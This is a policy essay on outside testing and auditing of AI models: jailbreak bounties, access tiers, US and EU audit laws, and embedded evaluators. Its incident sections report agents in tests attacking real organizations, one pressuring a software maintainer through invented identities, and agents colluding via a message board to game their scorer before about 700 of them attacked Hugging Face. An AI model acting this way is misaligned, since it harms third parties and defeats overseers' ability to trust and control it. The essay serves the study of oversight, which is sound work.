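Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks through private programs that choose their participants. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak has to draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its filters for authorized red teaming, so they don't have to break any rules. OpenAI also runs a private biology bounty, and both companies require a nondisclosure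 agreement.

These programs remove much of the legal uncertainty for the testers they admit, but the company chooses both the testers and what they test. Anyone who wants to measure bias or a model's advice on self-harm has to do so outside these programs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, so people concerned with severe risks are now making a complaint much like the one in the open letter. They write that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they know about. If so, when a researcher keeps quiet for fear of the consequences, a flaw that the company could have fixed remains.

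Anthropic's nondisclosure terms could also keep participants from warning other companies. Participants may not reveal any jailbreak outside the program without Anthropic's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still helps people get answers about biological weapons, but the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. It could extend that promise to the jailbreak program by letting participants report jailbreaks in confidence to any developer whose model has the same flaw.

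## Who may test for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may take part in their bounties for biology jailbreaks. Campaigners for outside testing of AI systems disagree about whether companies should keep that control when the test is dangerous. Those who want broad access expect companies to admit their friends and keep out their critics. Those who want restrictions fear that testers will leak or misuse a model's output, or that a test will damage other people's computers. Several tests did reach other people's computers in the summer of 2026, but AI companies or testers they had approved were running them.

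### Structured access

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone study or misuse the model, while withholding the model prevents both. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents structured access as a way to allow study while limiting misuse. The company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a connection it controls. It can give some users more functions than others, record what users do and cut off their access.

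Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked what researchers would need from a "research API", a connection built for outside researchers. They checked which kinds of access earlier studies had used most and interviewed AI researchers about their work. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They made recommendations for the API and wanted each researcher to get only the access their work required.

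Under that principle, researchers get more than an ordinary account and companies don't have to give away more than necessary, but somebody has to judge what is sufficient. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) chose not to define "sufficient access" in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, although they drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They did the work for RUSI, a British defense think tank, with support from Google.

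*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The lowest provides black-box access and minimal information about the model, the middle provides grey-box access and substantial information, and the highest provides white-box access and comprehensive information. The paper suggests that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update, and the highest might suit a model far more capable than earlier ones.

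These levels describe how deeply an evaluator can look into a model, which is separate from how dangerous the test is. A researcher who studies why a model prefers male applicants may need to see its internals, though her findings would not help anyone build a weapon. Asking a chatbot about pathogens can be more dangerous, but it requires only ordinary user access.

### Arguments for broad access

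In 2024, testers described favoritism toward well-connected applicants. Longpre and colleagues warned that a company may also prefer researchers who share its values. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that structured access could entrench existing inequalities among researchers.

The choice of testers also affects which harms they look for. Longpre and colleagues doubted that a company's own safety team could be large or varied enough to represent its users around the world. The Queer in AI workshop had already found this problem in Twitter's contest, whose scoring rubric missed common harms to queer people. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that companies often deny full access to organizations they have no relationship with. She wants independent institutes to test for threats to privacy and reliable information as well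 as for national security risks, the main concern of the US government's testing center.

Longpre and colleagues also argue that account bans and legal threats discourage honest people from studying a flaw but do little to stop criminals from exploiting it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, faced a similar problem after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards hindered them, according to Information Age. The staff turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

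This is a good argument for letting honest testers do whatever an attacker can already do with a public chatbot, but a weaker one for giving them a version without safeguards, which attackers don't normally have. To justify that, supporters of access need ARC's argument about what a thief could do with a stolen model. But only a few people need to test for this, so ARC's argument doesn't justify letting everyone do it.

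### Arguments for restriction

Testing whether a model will help with a pathogen is more dangerous than testing it for bias, because a successful test may produce the help. The danger has grown as models have learned more biology. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI had also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

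Charnock and colleagues favor more access, but they also describe its risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that refuses nothing to carry out a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues add that someone could steal an evaluator's login, or that access could remain open after the evaluation ends.

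Other industries have ways to reduce such risks, including staff screening, accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors read documents on site, and logs of everything they open. Charnock and colleagues think these measures would probably be enough. They also point out that if restrictions leave an evaluator with little time and access, the evaluator may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. In 2025 AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

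Some of these measures would be expensive for a small nonprofit. A university group could easily sign a confidentiality agreement, but it might not be able to afford a secure room or a security team. Even fair rules could therefore leave dangerous-capability testing to governments and a few specialist firms.

### Tests that reached real people and companies

In July 2026 AISI ran one type of cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the AI agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted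 that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the public versions have filters and, in some of the runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. But AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the instructions were correct.

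A week after AISI discovered the problem, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, a security firm it uses as an outside evaluator. The site shared its name with the fictional company in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had internet access by mistake, and that the case closely resembled one Anthropic had disclosed the week before. A source told Axios that the companies and their testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

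These testers had the companies' approval, so choosing trustworthy people is not enough. AISI's security team stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since July 25, three days before the alert. A smaller organization with the same access might have taken longer to notice. AISI has since begun to build tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

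The incidents are therefore a strong reason to set conditions for how people test AI agents. They hardly justify restricting researchers who study self-harm advice, because a chatbot that only answers their questions cannot attack anyone.

### The scientists' letter

On October 13, 2026, more than 400 scientists called for stricter containment of AI models. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want everyone who develops, deploys or tests models capable of cyberattacks to start by cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks (air gapping). An international body would then set standards for giving models more access and keep a record of containment failures. Companies and testers would have to report these failures, and the public would eventually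 learn of them. CNA reports that the signatories also called for independent oversight, arguing that voluntary promises were not enough.

An air gap would have prevented all 19 actions AISI recorded, since every one took place on the live internet, but it would also have made the exercise less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It plans to limit that access in future but not end it.

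Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect bad engineering and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agree about the engineering, and blamed some of the breaches on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If careless engineering caused the breaches, that is also a reason for enforceable standards.

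The proposal could make outside testing harder. Most evaluators reach a company's model over the internet. Under a full air gap, they would have to work inside an isolated facility, probably one owned by the developer or a government. Whoever runs the facility could decide whom to admit, unless the new oversight body also protected access for independent testers.

### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

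OpenAI already sorts users of its cybersecurity models into tiers. In April 2026 it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Members could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security tasks. Anthropic offered Mythos to only about 50 organizations, Dataconomy (2026) reported.

OpenAI set a stricter limit for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The company released the model broadly but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government, people who protect critical infrastructure, and companies in the trusted-access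 program. OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

It makes sense to give defenders a powerful tool before attackers get something similar. But defenders mainly want to find holes in their own systems, while an independent evaluator wants to find faults in Astra and in OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so some of its trusted testers may be its customers. Without the testers' names, outsiders can't tell whether the group includes anyone likely to criticize the company.

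Governments have controlled access too. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House official, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government was in effect licensing frontier models and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Ball accepted that the risks were serious but feared that narrow access would concentrate power among people who were already powerful. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, from security executives and technical leaders in the United States and allied countries, asked officials to lift the restrictions and assess AI risks openly.

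AISI's own work depends on such decisions. In September, Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release and said no organization outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico, whose sources traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. AISI had been able to test Astra before its release.

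The Trump administration reversed the policy in October. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models. If it can lose access through no fault of its own, a nonprofit that has annoyed a company or a government is in a much weaker position.

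### Three tests in three tiers

The dispute is easier to settle when the rules differ by type of test. The table applies minimum sufficient access to three examples.

| Test | Who may run it | What they may publish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give men and women different hiring advice? | Anyone with an ordinary account | Everything, including prompts and answers | The researcher |
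| Do the safeguards against self-harm advice work? | Anyone who registers a study, with or without a university post | Failure rates and harmless examples, with working prompts withheld while they remain dangerous | The company under published rules, with appeals to an independent reviewer |
| Can a model give real help with a dangerous pathogen? | Vetted teams with biosecurity expertise, in a secure facility | The conclusion, the general method and the limits of the team's access, but no dangerous questions or answers | A panel independent of the company, with biosecurity experts |

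In the hiring test, a researcher might repeatedly ask what salary an applicant should request, changing only the applicant's name. No single answer puts anyone in danger. If somebody abuses the permission, the company loses a little computing time, so it has no good reason to require approval before the study.

The self-harm test carries more risk because a person in crisis might sign up as a tester or read the published prompts. Registration gives the company a chance to notice a tester in crisis, and withholding prompts that still work reduces the risk to readers. Restricting the test to a few vetted laboratories would be excessive, since millions of people can already ask the same chatbot for advice.

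For the pathogen test, the team may need a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals can hide what the model knows. Giving the wrong person access could contribute to many deaths, which justifies screening the testers and keeping the details of the test secret. But if the team finds that a model is dangerous, the company should not be able to stop the team from saying so.

Even so, the subject alone shouldn't determine the tier. Suppose a researcher only wants to know how often a public chatbot refuses questions about pathogens. The company could run her approved questions on its own computers and send her only the number of refusals. An independent reviewer would have to check that number, but the researcher would never see a dangerous answer.

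### Drawing the line

Companies could stretch the word "hazardous" to cover research they dislike. Most plausibly, they would call every jailbreak hazardous, on the grounds that a wording that gets past the safeguards on self-harm might also work on questions about weapons. Some wordings do work on both, but classifying tests by technique would let companies move nearly all red teaming into the closed tier. Companies could instead let researchers try the wording on self-harm questions and report it privately, then check for themselves whether it works on questions about weapons.

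A short public list of restricted subjects would make it harder for companies to stretch the restrictions to cover other research. So would requiring the company to explain in writing why a study falls under the list, and having someone else hear any appeal within a fixed time. Embarrassment would never count as a hazard. Under these rules, Midjourney couldn't have excluded Reid Southen's tests of its image generator by calling them dangerous. But the list would need regular revision because models gain new abilities, and companies and governments would press for additions each time.

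Nobody has an ideal candidate to keep the list. Companies know their models best but have the most to hide. A government can bring in experts with access to secret information, but it may also use access as a bargaining chip or define danger only as a threat to national security. Universities and nonprofits, which Longpre and colleagues prefer, are more independent but may lack the expertise to judge a biological test. A panel drawn from all of these would be slower, but some delay is acceptable for the few tests in the closed tier.

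A safe harbor can exclude the pathogen test and still protect most of the research that led people to ask for a safe harbor. It would cover Southen's tests, the self-harm study and nearly all work on bias. The company could also promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith while keeping the power to close accounts over questions about pathogens.

The exclusion would do damage if it also covered people who come across dangerous material by accident. A researcher testing the story wording might find that it draws out far worse answers than she expected. If she could lose the safe harbor by reporting them, she has a reason to keep quiet about the flaw the company most needs to fix. Under the 2024 proposal, testers who come across other people's data must stop, report it and delete it. The same rule would work for hazardous answers.

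No safe harbor from an AI company could have covered the agents that AISI and Irregular ran on the internet. A company can permit tests of its own model, but it can't authorize anyone to attack someone else's website or deceive volunteers who maintain software.

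## Laws that require independent audits or outside evaluation

Companies decide whether to offer researchers a safe harbor and on what terms, but legislators can limit those choices. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, three years after New York City began requiring bias audits of hiring software. California followed in September with two laws about AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires an audit. The European Union has a voluntary code that provides for outside evaluation of the most capable models. Its binding Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of large online platforms and gives researchers a right to some of the platforms' data.

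| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo examination | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Companies that signed, for models with systemic risk | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Against what | The act, including the developer's own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model's systemic risks | The platform's duties under the DSA |
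| By whom | An independent auditor | From 2029, registered auditors only | Qualified outside evaluators | An independent auditing organization |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | No schedule | For new models, with exceptions | Yearly |
| Who pays | The developer | Whoever orders the audit | Not fixed, though some evaluators must get free access | The platform |
| What the public sees | A summary | Details about the auditors | A summary of the developer's risk report, where needed | The audit report, minus confidential parts |
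| Penalty | Reportedly up to $3 million per violation | Removal of the auditor from the registry, and referral for enforcement | None under the code itself, but fines under the EU's AI Act | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models that only the company's own staff use. Safety organizations particularly want outsiders to check these models.

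In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compare SB 315 with their own state's bills and give the most detailed account of the audit. Under SB 315, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. The state attorney general and the emergency-management agency may read the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

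The developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. If a company commits in its framework to testing whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests. But a company could still get a good report by following a framework that sets the danger threshold too high. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Because the developer chooses and hires the auditor, this is a second-party audit.

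The penalty is small for companies of this size. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, an aggregator's summary from the week the bill passed, puts the maximum at $3 million per violation. That is at most 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The summary also reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They already publish safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they follow those frameworks would require less change than a limit set by the state.

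SB 315 also preempts local AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a court applied the preemption to hiring software, Chicago could not copy New York City's bias-audit law.

### California's registry and verification organizations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

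Registered auditors must turn down work if they have a financial or other interest, beyond an ordinary fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit systems they helped build. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

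AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. Casper and colleagues would welcome that rule, since it should stop an auditor who only sent prompts to a model from implying that she saw more. But she must give the report to the company that hired her, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Fairness researchers are not guaranteed a place, although the agency is to consult civil society organizations "as appropriate". The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly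 does not require any developer to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit.

California legislators have tried several times to require AI audits. According to the Assembly committee's staff, earlier versions of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, included audit requirements, but the final laws did not. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures or rules of conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for choosing and supervising auditors. On that view, AB 1405 and SB 813 prepare for a later mandate. Two bills pending in July 2026, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would require yearly audits of companion chatbots.

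### Who supported the California bills

The table combines the positions that CalMatters lists for AB 1405 with those in the Assembly analysis and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It leaves out some organizations with no clear tie to any of the three research groups.

| Organization | AB 1405 | SB 813, April 2025 | SB 813, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechEquity Action, which works on economic fairness in technology | Support | Oppose | Not listed |
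| California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) | Support | Oppose | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance | Support | Not listed | Support |
| Eticas, which audits algorithms for bias | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Encode and the Secure AI Project, safety groups | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended |
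| Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813 | Support | Support | Support |
| Anthropic | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
| TechNet, an industry association | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |

No organization of security researchers appears in these records. The closest is A-LIGN, which sells security-compliance audits and supported AB 1405, a bill that would regulate its industry.

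The Alliance for Secure AI argued that the state lacked consistent testing requirements and a reliable standard for who is qualified to test. It wanted independent experts to write the technical standards because rules written into a statute could be out of date before they took effect. Encode worried that the governor would appoint too many members of the commission proposed in an earlier version of SB 813, and it secured some of the appointments for the legislature. The final law dropped the commission. Anthropic said AB 1405 would help create a body of qualified auditors.

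Industry opponents doubted that one framework could suit every use of AI. The Business Software Alliance objected to building a general system for auditors before legislators had identified the problem it was meant to solve. TechNet expected states to adopt conflicting definitions of good practice. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity to set standards for all of them. Most of the Chamber's objection no longer applied after the commission was removed from the bill.

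### The dispute over a liability shield

In 2025, TechEquity and CITED opposed an earlier, very different version of SB 813. It would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by a certified product, except where the misconduct was intentional.

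The Senate committee's staff described a hypothetical case in which a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers that compete for clients to lower their standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, had said it was one of the few organizations likely to qualify as a certifier.

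Supporters saw the protection as given in exchange for a higher standard of care. Negligence law requires reasonable care, whereas a certified developer would have had to show "heightened care" and follow best practices that independent experts kept up to date. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that agencies can't write rules fast enough for AI, and that the bill would give companies an incentive to meet demanding standards. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that it would improve safety without imposing excessive bureaucracy on California's developers.

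TechEquity, CITED and the Children's Advocacy Institute replied that the legislature could simply require developers to meet safety standards, as it does for other dangerous products. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a careful company didn't need the shield, because it could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's standards, and the court could decide whether those standards were good enough.

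McNerney first agreed to weaken the defense to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The signed law contains no presumption and instead provides that performing an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway, and it answers the main objection. Companies may still get some benefit, because the clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. A developer could tell a jury about the audit and say little about its results, though the injured person's lawyer would presumably ask for them. Verification organizations may also take payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. That rule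 removes the most direct pressure, but the organizations still have a reason to please companies that could hire them again.

### New York and Congress

New York's legislature also removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027, before passing it in June 2025. The bill introduced that March would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires independent audits, so Illinois is the only one of the three states that does.

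In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, an early step that has no legal force. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed verification organization twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organizations, receive their results and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. An auditor that was lenient with a client would risk its license, which is a stronger deterrent than anything in SB 315's audit terms.

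### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and red-team them, but doesn't require outsiders to do the work. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does require outside evaluators for companies that choose to sign its safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

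Under that chapter, a company has independent external evaluators test a new model for systemic risks. It can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

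The signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This promise combines the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues asked for. The evaluators accept much the same duties as in the 2024 proposal, and they must not endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, much less than the usual 90 days.

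The promise protects evaluators the company has given access to. Each company publishes its criteria for applications but judges the applications itself, so it can still turn away a critic. The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A researcher who studies bias or self-harm advice would have to persuade the company that her subject is a systemic risk. She also probably could not enforce the promise in court, since the company makes it under a voluntary code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the code itself.

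### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, for data that a very large platform holds internally. No American law in this comparison offers that right. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their projects must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights and public health, so the fairness researchers' usual subjects easily qualify.

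If the regulator approves a request for data, the platform must provide it. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. The regulator decides whether to make the changes. This process largely keeps companies from picking their own examiners.

A separate paragraph of the DSA covers data that anyone can see on a platform. It extends to researchers at nonprofits, who don't need a university post or a regulator's approval. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, in part because X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had based its American lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate on the same kind of ban.

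Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, but not permission to create false accounts or attack a platform's safeguards. It applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, so a researcher could use it to study a chatbot only if the chatbot belonged to one of those services.

### The uninvited tester under these laws

Suppose the self-harm researcher tests a chatbot in Illinois in 2028, while an auditor is examining the developer under SB 315. The auditor can read internal records and interview staff. The researcher's account is still subject to the terms of service, and the developer can close it the same day. SB 315 protects employees who report safety concerns, but she isn't an employee. The auditor may never look at self-harm advice, because the act addresses catastrophic risk.

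AB 1405 could make an outside researcher's position worse. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A study of whether a chatbot follows its protocol arguably assesses a process "necessary for compliance with state law", and from 2029 AB 1405 bars any "person" from conducting such an audit without registering. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since it defined an AI auditor as somebody who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and most of the auditor's duties presuppose a client. But a cautious university lawyer could read the ban literally. The agency has the power to exempt unpaid research by regulation before the ban begins.

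None of the American laws both requires outside examination and protects uninvited researchers. The EU's code combines evaluation with a promise not to retaliate, but it is voluntary and covers only evaluators the company has admitted. The DSA comes closest among binding laws, since it requires yearly audits of large platforms and lets a regulator grant researchers access over a company's objection. To protect the self-harm researcher, a legislature would have to apply a similar rule to AI models and also ban companies from suing good-faith testers or closing their accounts, which the DSA does not do.

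## Evaluators inside AI companies: the 2026 dispute over terms

Outsiders generally need an invitation to examine an American AI company from the inside, until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. OpenAI invited outsiders in during July 2026, after its AI agents hacked another company. By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced seven arrangements with outside evaluators, following months of argument over what evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish.

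### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to break into a piece of software on its own. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents found they could leave one another messages in a software store that OpenAI ran for them, and they worked together on ways to fool the program they expected to score their work. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

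These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. METR had published its ideas for such investigations on July 28. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see whether the behavior changed.

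A day later, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation of seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation was planned for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the researchers spent six days there over three visits because the data had gaps. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. These could show how the attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. The researchers pointed out the gaps but didn't receive a fuller set until the last visit. It contained nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board and brought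 the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on roughly a fifth of those transcripts.

The researchers could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

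METR took no payment. OpenAI supplied free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the researchers could state at the top of their report whether redactions had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they wrote that none had. One of the gaps they did mention was how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

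More troublingly, METR and Redwood said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters. Readers can't spot softened wording the way they can spot a marked redaction. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Their terms were also better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when the whole report needed OpenAI's approval.

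### Promises in September

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of advanced models. His plan's first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period with access to its staff and internal systems. This would address the limited access and time that Charnock and colleagues had criticized in January.

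Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator before they had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

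On September 29 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this voluntary one-page document, the companies agree to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR reported. The accord contains no details on how the reviews should work. Because either an auditor or an evaluator is enough, a company could probably satisfy it with a study of one risk, with no stated criteria or verdict.

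### The evaluators' conditions

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. Reuters lists three:

- Independent control of findings: this would rule out the terms of METR's June evaluation.
- Broad access to AI companies: without it, an evaluator can answer only the questions for which the company chooses to supply evidence.
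- Protection from retaliation: a company that dislikes a report doesn't have to censor it, because it can simply decline to invite the evaluator back.

Reuters named only one signatory, Geoffrey Hinton, who is known for his warnings about severe risks. That doesn't show how much support the letter had among fairness or security researchers. But Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias contest, made a similar point about retaliation to Reuters. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", and that companies could use it as leverage over what evaluators report.

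### Negotiations over publication

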